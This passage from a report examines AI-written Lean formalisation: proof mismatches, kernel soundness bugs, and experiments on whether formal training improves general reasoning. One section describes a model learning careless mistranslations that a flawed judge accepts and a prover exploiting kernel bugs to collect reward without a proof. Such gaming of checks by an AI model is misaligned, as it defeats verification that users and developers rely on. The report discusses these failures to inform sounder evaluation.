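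The second is a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between two solutions, whereas the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space. The paper's proof cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, but the Lean proof needs only a special case that is easier to prove.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is therefore no reason to doubt the theorem, but it matters to mathematicians who want to understand the paper or reuse its intermediate results, because the Lean code does not verify those results as the paper states them.

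The usual procedure for formalising a proof makes mismatches like this likely. A model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, using the written proof only as a guide. The model can replace a step that is difficult to formalise, and it must replace a wrong step for the kernel to accept the code.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In their written proof, they wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A user who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

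Translating the Lean proof back into English does not solve the problem, because someone still has to check that the English is faithful to the code and that its reasoning matches the original. Bastounis and colleagues also argue from computability theory that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. This rules out a translator that is guaranteed to be faithful for every text, but not one that is reliable on the papers people actually write.

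### Bugs in the checker and independent kernels

The kernel can also be wrong. A soundness bug is a mistake that allows a proof of a contradiction, and since every statement follows from a contradiction, one such bug can make any statement provable.

In the release of 14 September 2026, Lean's developers fixed three bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). An OpenAI researcher had found all three using the company's internal models. Each bug needed specially constructed input, so it was very unlikely to be triggered by accident in ordinary use. Such bugs are more serious when proofs come from an untrusted source, such as a model under strong pressure to produce something the kernel accepts.

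Independent checkers reduce this risk. Lean can export a proof term, and a separate program, written by other people in another programming language, can check it from the beginning. If two checkers each accept one in a thousand invalid proofs, and their failures are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million.

In practice the protection is weaker than that. Different programmers can make the same mistake, and one of the September bugs also affected an independent checker, although that checker caught the known attacks based on another of the bugs. Someone trying to deceive the checkers can also combine unrelated bugs. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's notes for an earlier fix, describes a kernel bug that the independent checker did not share. However, the checker had a different bug, and a researcher showed that a single proof could exploit both. Developers have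 fixed these bugs too, and the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, now runs competing checkers on both valid and invalid proofs.

Some false proofs come from faults outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case where Lean's compiled code disagreed with its logical definitions. The company used this mismatch to make the editor display its usual marks of approval next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The command `#print axioms` revealed an extra axiom that allowed the proof to rely on compiled code, so a user who ran the command, as is standard advice, would have noticed.

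The strictest checks so far may be those on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the company's model Claude and released in November 2026. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities verified it within a day. They exported the proof so that harmful code in the source files couldn't interfere, then ran it through the official kernel and several independent checkers. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

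The two communities certified the formal statement of the hypothesis as well as the proof. Certifying the statement is a separate task, and more checkers would not have helped with it. Even after the strictest procedure in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a user still has to trust that the statement contains no mistakes and is not presented misleadingly. Alpöge published no conventional proof, so there was no written argument to compare with the code.

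### What a model learns from a flawed check

If the reward also depends on a judge that checks whether each translation keeps the problem's meaning, the model stops translating every problem as "false", but it can still learn to produce mistranslations that the judge accepts.

Suppose a generally good judge often misses errors involving subtraction on natural numbers. For one kind of problem, careful translations compile 40 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 90 per cent of those, so their average reward is 0.36. Careless translations that use natural numbers are simpler and compile 70 per cent of the time. If the judge accepts 60 per cent of those, their average reward is 0.42, and training will make the model more careless. If the judge accepted only 10 per cent, their average reward would be 0.07, and training would favour careful translations.

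A judge's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether it catches mistakes that the model can easily repeat. Running the judge several times will usually correct its random errors, but if it consistently overlooks a particular mistake, repetition won't help and the model can learn to make that mistake. A judge can also be too strict. Li and colleagues point out that a test that rejects valid rewordings will hinder a translator trained against it.

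Prover models are less exposed because their statements are fixed in advance, but a prover that came across a bug in the kernel could still get the reward for any theorem without proving it. OpenAI's models have already found such bugs when asked to look for them. Running several checkers during training would make such bugs harder to exploit, but would require more computation.

A flawed judge could also undermine the careful habits that formalisation is supposed to teach, because a model that isn't penalised for dropping the difficult conditions is less likely to learn to keep track of them.

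## Controlled experiments on transfer to other reasoning

An ideal experiment on whether formalisation itself improves general reasoning would train three copies of a model with the same amount of compute. One would train on proofs in Lean, another on the same theorems and proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and the third on program code that contains no proofs. The third copy would be included to rule out the possibility that almost any further practice at long, structured answers raises a model's scores. The researchers would then test all three without Lean on legal, medical and planning problems in plain English.

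The tests would also need many questions. Suppose two equally able models each answer 1,000 questions and get about 60 per cent right. If their results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points, so a true effect of one point would be hard to detect. Giving both models the same questions reduces this error, but training results also vary from run to run.

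No published study appears to have run this experiment. The closest studies use little formal material, a different kind of checker, or models that never write formal proofs.

### Adding formal code to ordinary training

The closest match is an experiment by Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Informal to Formal*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on general instructions and answers, with and without about 14,000 further examples from formal verification. Nine-tenths of the formal code in these was in Rocq or Lean, and the rest was in three languages for specifying programs and systems. In four-fifths of the examples, the model had to turn a detailed English description into formal code, so the training resembled autoformalisation more than proof search.

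The team ran the comparison with two general datasets. UltraChat consists of conversations, while Tulu 3 focuses more on core skills such as mathematics and programming. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | UltraChat | UltraChat and formal code | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3 and formal code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 62.6 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 63.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 19.5 | 31.7 | 64.0 | 64.6 |
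| MBPP (programming) | 36.4 | 35.2 | 48.8 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 61.3 | 62.3 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 17.5 | 16.2 | 27.4 | 29.5 |

The formal examples taught the models to write formal code. With Tulu 3, the success rate for writing pieces of Rocq rose from 0.7 to 36.6 per cent. But on BIG-Bench Hard, the only test here of reasoning outside mathematics and programming, scores changed by less than a point, falling in one comparison and rising in the other.

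The only large gain is on HumanEval, where the UltraChat model went from 32 to 52 correct programs out of 164. The Tulu 3 model, which had already been trained on programming, went from 105 to 106. The UltraChat model's fine-tuning probably included so little code that many kinds of code would have helped. Its score on the other programming test fell slightly, so even this improvement was narrow. Cao and colleagues suggest that formal data may improve coding, reasoning and mathematics, but their results give little support to the claim about reasoning.

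The models with formal examples also had more training than the models without them, so even a clear gain would have been hard to interpret. The small effect is hard to interpret too, because 14,000 short examples is very little training compared with the 33.7 billion tokens of preparatory material used for the daVinci provers. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a little formalisation quickly makes a model a better reasoner, but it is weak evidence about training on the scale that an AI company could afford. The nearest thing to evidence at that scale is Meituan's prover, which did slightly worse than a general-purpose model from the same base on most tests that didn't involve Lean, though their training also differed in other ways.

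### Learning to check steps

Formal training carried over more clearly when the model judged reasoning rather than produced it. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to mark each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. Isabelle labelled 20,000 steps in formal solutions to school word problems, and Z3, an automatic solver, labelled another 20,000 steps from logic exercises. A solver like Z3 checks a step by looking for a way that the premises could be true and the conclusion false. If there is none, the step is valid.

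The team then tested the trained models as checkers of reasoning in ordinary English. A language model wrote seven solutions to each question, and the checker chose the solution whose lowest-rated step had the highest rating. One question was when Sarah could have gone to an art show, given that Lisa saw her at the office from 11am to 2pm. One solution gave 11am to 2pm as the answer. Llama 3.1 8B rated the step with this answer 0.94 out of 1 before training and 0.06 afterwards.

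Llama 3.1 8B's average score on five tests rose from 75.3 to 80.4 per cent when it was trained only on steps that Isabelle had labelled. Only one of the tests was in mathematics, and the others included deciding whether one sentence follows from another and tracking objects as people swap them. This is the most direct evidence so far that training on a proof assistant's labels can improve a skill outside mathematics.

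The effect was much smaller in other models. With both kinds of training data, the average gain on the same five tests was 5.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.2 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.7 points for the newest model, Qwen 3 4B. That model started with the highest average, 86.5 per cent, so it had the least room to improve. It may also have learned to check its reasoning during its original training, in which case a frontier model would gain even less.

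Comparing a checker before and after formal training does not show that the formal material was necessary, because practice at marking informal solutions might have worked just as well. Kamoi and colleagues partly address this by testing two existing checkers, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, that had trained on informal mathematics. Those two averaged 52.2 and 50.8 per cent on the sentence tests, compared with 55.6 for the formally trained checker. On three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, they scored 74.0 and 77.2, compared with 80.0. However, they did better than the formally trained checker on an exam covering many subjects but no mathematics, scoring 56.8 and 57.6 compared with 54.8.

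The informal checkers had trained on different problems and on noisier labels, which came from continuing each solution several times and counting how often it reached the right answer. The advantage of formal training could therefore come entirely from more accurate labels rather than from the formal language. Training on accurate labels can also make a checker too strict. The formally trained checker gave a lower rating to a solution that rounded 5.444… to 5.44, although the rounding was harmless because the problem asked for a whole number.

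This result matters for general capability because a better checker can choose among a general model's answers or supply rewards for its training. However, the checkers always output a single word, "correct" or "incorrect", and did not learn to formalise anything. Kamoi and colleagues think the skill carried over so easily because of this one-word format. Learning to write pages of Isabelle changes a model's way of answering much more than learning to give one-word verdicts.

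### Lean as a source of rewards

A proof assistant can also help train a model that never uses it. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models by reinforcement learning on 7,500 competition problems in ordinary English. The usual method rewards attempts that match an answer key. *JURY-RL* needs no key. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the training program takes the most common answer. Other software translates the claim that this answer is correct into Lean and tries to prove it. If Lean accepts a proof, the attempts with that answer get a reward. If not, they get a small penalty, and the remaining attempts get more or less reward according to how many of the others agree with them.

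The two versions used the same models and problems, so this is one of the cleaner comparisons available. The table shows their average scores on four tests outside mathematics: two of programming, one of following instructions, and one of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

| Model | Before training | Reward from an answer key | Reward from Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8 | 31.7 | 30.8 |
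| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.5 | 31.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.1 | 38.3 | 40.1 |

Training on mathematics raised all three averages, and the source of the reward made little difference. Lean's small advantage on Qwen2.5-7B comes mostly from the multi-subject test, where that model scored 50.0 per cent with Lean's reward and 45.1 per cent with the answer key. On the same test, one of the other two models scored 0.3 points higher with Lean's reward than with the answer key, and the other scored 1.3 points lower.

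Some of this improvement comes from something other than better reasoning. The smallest model's score on one programming test rose from 7.5 to 33.7 per cent with the answer key, probably largely because it learned to present answers in the expected form. In another version of the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B received random rewards whenever Lean's check failed, and it scored 22.0 per cent on the other programming test, well above the 12.8 it reached with the answer key. Llama-3.2-3B became worse at following instructions under both rewards, falling from 54.4 to about 50 per cent.

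Since the trained models never wrote Lean, the experiment cannot support the claim that formalising arguments teaches general reasoning. It does show that formalisation could affect general capability in another way, because developers with a good translator and a good prover could train a general model on problems whose answers nobody has written down. The version tested here matched an answer key, even though about 15 per cent of the answers it accepted were wrong, mainly because of faults in translation. It should improve as translators do.

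### Checking logic with automatic solvers

Several groups have trained models on reasoning that an automatic solver can check. Solvers handle a narrower range of mathematics than proof assistants, and a model using a solver does not have to write the proof. But both kinds of training encourage a similar habit of making every step explicit, so these experiments are relevant to the broader claim that formal discipline improves reasoning.

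The largest gain is in Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*. One model learned to reason in ordinary language. Another learned to alternate between ordinary language and short pieces of formal code, which it ran to check its reasoning. On 500 questions in each of three areas, the numbers of correct answers were:

| Area | Ordinary language only | With formal checks |
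|---|---|---|
| Logic | 219 | 291 |
| Mathematics | 163 | 243 |
| General | 166 | 213 |

Overall, this is an increase from 36.5 to 49.8 per cent. But the second model could still run its code during the test, and the code could calculate and search through possibilities as well as check logic. The increase could therefore have come from running the code rather than from learning to reason better. To measure the effect of the training itself, the team would have had to test the model without letting it run code.

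Formal checks contradicted 39.3 per cent of the steps in solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 52.4 per cent in solutions that reached a wrong one. Some of these contradictions may come from errors in translating the steps into code. If most are genuine, rewarding a model only for its final answers leaves a lot of bad reasoning uncorrected, which is a reason to train on checked steps.

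Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, did so with reinforcement learning. Their model breaks its reasoning into single steps, each naming the premises and the rule it uses. A solver checks whether each step is valid, and later steps may rely only on conclusions that have passed. A correct answer brings credit only to the steps that led to it, so the model isn't rewarded for true but irrelevant statements. Accuracy improved on three logic benchmarks, though the models had trained on only one of them. This is transfer between very similar tasks, because all three benchmarks involve deciding what follows from given premises. The problems also supply every premise in formal notation, so the model doesn't have to translate them from ordinary language.

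*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) compares three versions of a model on logic puzzles, one of which wrote Lean directly. On hard puzzles, the Lean version answered 92.3 per cent correctly, compared with 91.3 per cent for a version that reasoned in ordinary language and learned only from its final answers. On puzzles harder than any in training, the Lean version dropped to 83.2 per cent and the ordinary-language version to 87.0. The third version, which wrote simple structured steps for a program to check, did best on these harder puzzles, at 91.9 per cent. Checking each step therefore helped with puzzles harder than those in training, but writing in Lean did not. The puzzles need little of what Lean offers beyond basic logic, and its syntax gives a model more chances to make mistakes.

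### Logic before language

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model on formal material first, unlike the experiments above, which added it after the model had already learned from a great deal of text. They trained a 254-million-parameter model from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of logical derivations. Each example listed the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and the model had to predict the next step. They then discarded the parts of the model that represented the logical symbols and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

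The experiment compared the model trained on logic with three others. One was trained on the same text but had no symbolic training, and two were trained on different symbolic tasks for roughly as long as the first was trained on logic.

| Symbolic training before text | Average on 17 language tasks |
|---|---|
| Logical derivations | 87.4% |
| Matching nested brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting and combining sets | 76.8% |

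The tasks included forming words, manipulating strings, reading comprehension and combinations of simple skills. The model that began with logic reached an average of 80 per cent after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model that began from scratch. The bracket and sorting results make it unlikely that just any symbolic exercise would have helped as much. The gain also cannot come from memorised notation, because the researchers had discarded the symbols. Of all the results in this area, this one best fits the idea that training on logic teaches models something general.

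The choice of tasks may make the gain look larger than it is. The researchers kept a task only if at least one of the symbolically trained models reached 80 per cent on it, which would have excluded any task that only the model without symbolic training had learned. The models differed little on broader measures. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 11.07 after training on logic and 11.18 without symbolic training, and the model trained on brackets matched the one trained on logic. All four models did about equally well on a standard grammar test.

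The derivations used 247 rules from elementary logic, with no library of mathematics and no informal arguments to translate. The model was also very small. Large models' pretraining data already includes code, mathematics and some Lean, which may provide the same benefit as the derivations. The experiment suggests that logic can help a model learn language efficiently early in training, but it doesn't show whether formal proofs would add anything to a model that can already reason.

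In 2024 Morishita and colleagues trained already-trained language models further on reasoning from a large set of artificial logic problems. According to Kamoi and colleagues, who used some of the same problems, the symbolic version transferred poorly. Morishita and colleagues therefore rewrote the symbolic solutions in ordinary language and used a training method designed to reduce forgetting. If logic helps with other subjects only after it is put into English, the benefit comes from the reasoning rather than the formal language, and training on Lean code would be an inefficient way to teach that reasoning.

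### Bringing in a prover without further training

Another approach leaves the models unchanged and uses a prover to help with informal problems. *Let's Reason Formally* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, with Kimina-Prover, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean. Qwen3-8B first rewords the question as a claim that an answer exists, and a translator converts the claim into Lean. The prover receives both the original question and the Lean statement. In practice, it works out an answer in ordinary language before writing any Lean, and Qwen3-8B then extracts that answer from the prover's reasoning.

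With 16 attempts per problem, the combination solved 89.8 per cent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 85.2 per cent for Qwen3-8B alone. On 83 problems from the AMC, an American school competition, it solved 84.3 per cent, compared with 79.5. These gains are small, and the prover may not account for all of them, because the combination also uses more models and more stages.

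Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the specialist prover with Qwen3-8B and keeping the other stages. The score on MATH-500 fell only to 88.3 per cent, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. On the 83 AMC problems, the score fell to 80.7 per cent. This removed three-quarters of the gain, but the difference was three correct answers. Averaged over the two tests, the improvement was less than five points, and the specialist prover accounted for about half of it.

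Some of that half may have little to do with Lean. Answers were limited to 8,192 tokens, and on the problems that only the combination solved, Qwen3-8B alone typically got stuck reconsidering its work and gave no valid answer. A model less prone to this could do better for that reason alone. The system also never used Lean to check the answers. And since the two models differ in much more than their training on proofs, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that training. At most it shows that a Lean-trained prover can still solve informal mathematics problems, including some that a general model misses.

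Having to write Lean can make a model's informal reasoning worse. *FATE* (2025), which introduces a series of algebra benchmarks, reports a test of the general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1 on one set of difficult problems. When the model only had to solve them in ordinary language, 43 per cent of its solutions were correct. Showing it the formal statement as well lowered the accuracy of its informal solutions to 39 per cent, and also requiring a Lean proof lowered it to 33 per cent. Asking for the informal proof before the Lean made no real difference. The drop comes from doing two jobs at once, and it might be smaller for a model trained on Lean. But tests that require Lean can underestimate how well a model reasons, so a fair test of transfer has to leave Lean out.

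### Training on informal mathematics

There is more evidence about training on ordinary mathematics, which the ideal experiment would use as a comparison. That evidence suggests that the training method can affect transfer as much as the subject does.

Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, some by reinforcement learning and some by supervised fine-tuning. The models trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while the fine-tuned models often did not and tended to lose some of their general abilities. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model already produces, while fine-tuning trains it to imitate solutions from another source, which changes more of its behaviour.

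If the same is true of Lean, training translators largely by having them imitate paired examples, as is done with many, should transfer little to other reasoning. The small changes in the experiment with Rocq and Lean code suggest this too. Training provers on their own attempts should transfer more, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods by training the same model on Lean in both ways.

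Even reinforcement learning does not transfer reliably. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu et al., ICLR 2026) compared open models with the base models they came from, and also trained models on one subject at a time. Both comparisons showed large gains on tasks similar to the training material, but gains on other tasks were inconsistent and could vanish when a task required a different pattern of reasoning. This suggests that training in Lean may transfer poorly to law or medicine, where much of the work is weighing evidence rather than deriving consequences.

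In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation and tables to see which subjects benefit from training on others. The models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but improved much at the remaining three only when trained on them directly. The researchers link this to pretraining, which covers the first three subjects much more heavily than the other three.

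On this explanation, reinforcement learning mostly helps a model use what it has already learned, and practice in one well-covered subject can help it use its knowledge of another. A prover might then improve at science or programming after training on Lean, but it might have improved just as much after training on school algebra. Logic puzzles would be a better test of the effect of Lean in particular, because they are close to formal proof and models improved little at them after training on other subjects.

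## What frontier systems show, 2024 to 2026

The controlled experiments used small models and short training runs. AI companies train far larger models for much longer, and between 2024 and 2026 their systems went from school competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis. The order in which abilities appeared offers some clues, though this history is not a controlled comparison. If systems specialised for formal proof gained abilities first and general models followed, formal training might be a source of general ability. If general models became good at Lean without much training aimed at it, general ability would seem to improve formal proving instead.

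### Olympiad results in 2024 and 2025

In 2024, specialised systems were ahead of general-purpose models. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for finding Lean proofs, solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. But people had to translate the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and it searched for up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

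At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold without a proof assistant. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limits. Each solved the first five problems and scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Among systems that write proofs in Lean, de Moura lists a gold medal for Harmonic's Aristotle and a silver for ByteDance's Seed-Prover.

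OpenAI's researchers credited general methods, and Jerry Tworek wrote that the team had done very little work specific to the olympiad. Noam Brown said the organisers had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to enter a Lean version of the contest, but the company declined because it was focusing on reasoning in ordinary language. This is good evidence that the model didn't need Lean during the contest, but it doesn't rule out Lean in the training data, which Brown described only as high-quality mathematics. Google said that its training used theorem-proving data but didn't specify whether the theorems were formal. DeepMind already had AlphaProof's large stock of Lean proofs, so some may have gone into the general model.

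The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results closely, because a team of students would score much higher if it had several days, could work together and submitted only its best answers. It is unclear how far the general models had overtaken the specialised ones, because the companies disclosed too little about how many attempts their systems made and how they chose among them.

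Gold came sooner than some careful forecasters expected. In February 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a probability of under 8 per cent that an AI would reach gold under contest conditions by the end of 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, put it above 16 per cent. They agreed that Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit for such a result, because he had thought it at least twice as likely (log₂(16/8) = 1). Christiano also gave a probability of less than 4 per cent that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither general model solved problem 6, the hardest that year. The forecasts were about timing, so the early result is evidence of fast progress but not of its cause.

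### General models and specialised provers

Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, compared eleven general-purpose models with three specialist models on 50 problems from each of two benchmarks, miniF2F and miniCTX. miniF2F contains isolated competition problems, while miniCTX problems come with new definitions and lemmas that the proof has to use, as in a real formalisation project. Each model either made 32 separate attempts at a problem or revised its proof over up to 32 rounds, using Lean's error messages.

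With revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result on miniF2F, proving 92 per cent of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the best on miniCTX, proving 86 per cent. Two of the specialists, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and Mistral's Leanstral, were above average on miniF2F. On miniCTX, with separate attempts, all three specialists scored more than 20 percentage points below the weakest general model. Klingner and colleagues suggest that the specialists had adapted too closely to problems without context. Practice in Lean seems unlikely to help a model with unfamiliar legal problems if it doesn't prepare the model for unfamiliar definitions in Lean.

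However, the comparison disadvantaged the specialist models, which are much smaller than the leading general models. The two Goedel models also gave almost identical answers on every attempt, probably because a setting meant to vary their output didn't work. With only 50 problems, a score of 86 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

General ability does not automatically turn into skill at Lean. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) compares general models with Lean-trained ones at 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. At each size, the Lean-trained model's success rate was 33 to 38 percentage points higher, and the 8-billion-parameter Lean-trained model beat the 32-billion-parameter general one. Supplying relevant facts from Mathlib, or from a graph of mathematical knowledge, never added more than three points. *MathAdv* (2026) similarly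 reports only modest accuracy in Lean for GPT-5.4, despite its broad knowledge of mathematics.

Mistral AI's *Leanstral*, published in March 2026, introduces a prover that uses about 6 billion parameters at a time. The company tested it on changes that contributors had made to a project formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. The test required completing the proofs and defining new concepts correctly.

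| Model | Cost of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,650 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $549 | 23.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $184 | 23.0 |
| Leanstral, 1 attempt | $18 | 21.9 |
| Leanstral, 2 attempts | $36 | 26.3 |
| Leanstral, 16 attempts | $290 | 31.9 |

Leanstral also beat much larger open general models. Kimi-K2.5 scored about 20, and Qwen3.5 needed four attempts to reach 25.4. The strongest general model scored clearly higher than Leanstral, but at 92 times the cost of one Leanstral attempt. Specialist training seems to have improved efficiency more than peak performance, though Mistral designed both the model and the test.

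The later Leanstral 1.5 solved every miniF2F problem and 587 of the 672 in PutnamBench, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B* describes the model, which accepts images as well as text, as part of the general-purpose Mistral Small 4 family. A specialist of this kind is a general model with extra Lean training, so its success can't be credited to that training alone.

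### What tools add

A few years ago, a general model usually needed fine-tuning before it could write much Lean, but *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that recent models have largely closed the gap. Many developers now build software around an unmodified model. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes a program that has a general model plan a proof, split it into lemmas and repair its Lean code. Without fine-tuning, the program solved 10 of 23 problems in a difficult benchmark, more than the best published open-source system. The program still depended on the model's ability to find useful lemmas and judge whether they were true.

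A similar result appears in software verification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a trial of several provers on programs that came with formal specifications. In one collection of 183 tasks, Claude Code, a general coding agent, proved 136 using Lean tools, and Aristotle proved 132. An agent that added semantic search and other tools to Claude Code proved 159. Provers that wrote a whole proof at once did much worse, but they had only one attempt and never saw Lean's error messages.

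Researchers in the field had not expected general agents to do this well. A formal methods specialist writing in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* calls Claude Code's skill very surprising, but notes that it still needed a person to manage the project. De Moura's zlib example is stronger evidence, because the AI in that example had no special training for theorem proving. He also had ten agents build a small programming language in Lean over a weekend and prove 52 theorems about it, without writing any of the code himself.

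Heavy specialisation can suppress a general skill. Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* reports that the original model called software tools correctly 89.4 per cent of the time, while the specialised one almost never did, even when told to. A small amount of further training on Lean tasks that involved tools restored its general ability to use them. Training in Lean did improve performance elsewhere in this case, but the model was recovering a skill it had already learned. The improvement probably came from the practice with tools, since the earlier training on Lean had suppressed the skill.

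### Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected a full formalisation to take years. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents completed one in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives the formalisation's length as 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

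The research model was general-purpose and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. But they occasionally suggested priorities, and the agents adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. The agents also had a published proof to follow, so they were formalising known mathematics.

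The agents did much of the work in ordinary mathematical language. Before agents worked on a statement, others usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another had wrongly assumed a bound on the denominators in a series. The second agent expanded the series by hand, found that the denominators grew without limit and abandoned its plan. On the fourth day, an agent checking a lemma that a colleague had expected to take days found that the proof relied on a theorem of Kenneth Ribet's, which was expected to take months. Anthropic had Claude choose most of the published excerpts and did not check their mathematics independently, so they are better as illustrations than as a measure of how well the agents reasoned.

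These examples suggest that large formalisations depend heavily on informal judgement. Before Lean can help, a model has to know what a theorem should mean, remember the literature and notice when a plan won't work. Szegedy expected formalisation to require this kind of understanding and hoped that models would gain it by learning to formalise. In these examples, though, it may have come mainly from general training.

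The agents were not as good at organising themselves. In the first attempts they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which. The run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 460 for every line of the finished proof.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a human effort at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem, doubted in July 2025 that success at the olympiad would soon lead to help with research. After reviewing the finished proof, he called it an extraordinary achievement and said others could now build on such machine-written formalisations. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow compares the change to ordinary programming, where people can now leave the code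 to an AI. One reader replied that someone who doesn't know Lean can't tell what the AI has formalised.

### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI gave a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations to agents running on an internal model that it had been training since 28 August 2026. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it produced a proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier and less capable model, then took 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof. The Lean proof doesn't follow the written one at every point, but the less capable model's success suggests that formalising the result was easier than finding it.

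This fits Hilton's view of translation as laborious coding better than the idea that formalisation drives mathematical insight. OpenAI says the agents could run code but does not say whether they used Lean during the search. The agents also built on important human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had used an infinite series of layers to build solutions that broke down. The AI systems solved the remaining difficulty, which was keeping the force on the fluid smooth once the layers were combined.

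Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with Claude to find the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that several checkers accepted in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which are closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work, in which Alpöge directed the search towards certain approaches and Claude developed the arguments. In a note quoted by Mint, Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced me near the finish line".

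Lean was much more important to this result than to the olympiad medals. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof would be far too long for a person to check if printed. Without a formal version, mathematicians might have had to wait years to find out whether Alpöge and Claude were right. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge has admitted that the code is messy and that much of it may prove unnecessary.

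Anthropic also sees a benefit during the search for a proof. Many of Claude's recent results were formalised alongside the proofs, and Anthropic reports that Claude appears to test its ideas with partial Lean proofs, much as it might run a numerical simulation. A proof assistant can therefore help a general model achieve more even if training on Lean teaches it nothing about other subjects. People worried about general capability would have reason to care about this effect as well as about such transfer.

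### What the companies disclose about training

To judge transfer, outsiders would need to know how much Lean each general model was trained on, and at what stage. The companies' public accounts of these results include very little of this information.

| System | Description of the model | Lean in its training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model, 2025 | General reasoning model | Not stated; high-quality mathematics |
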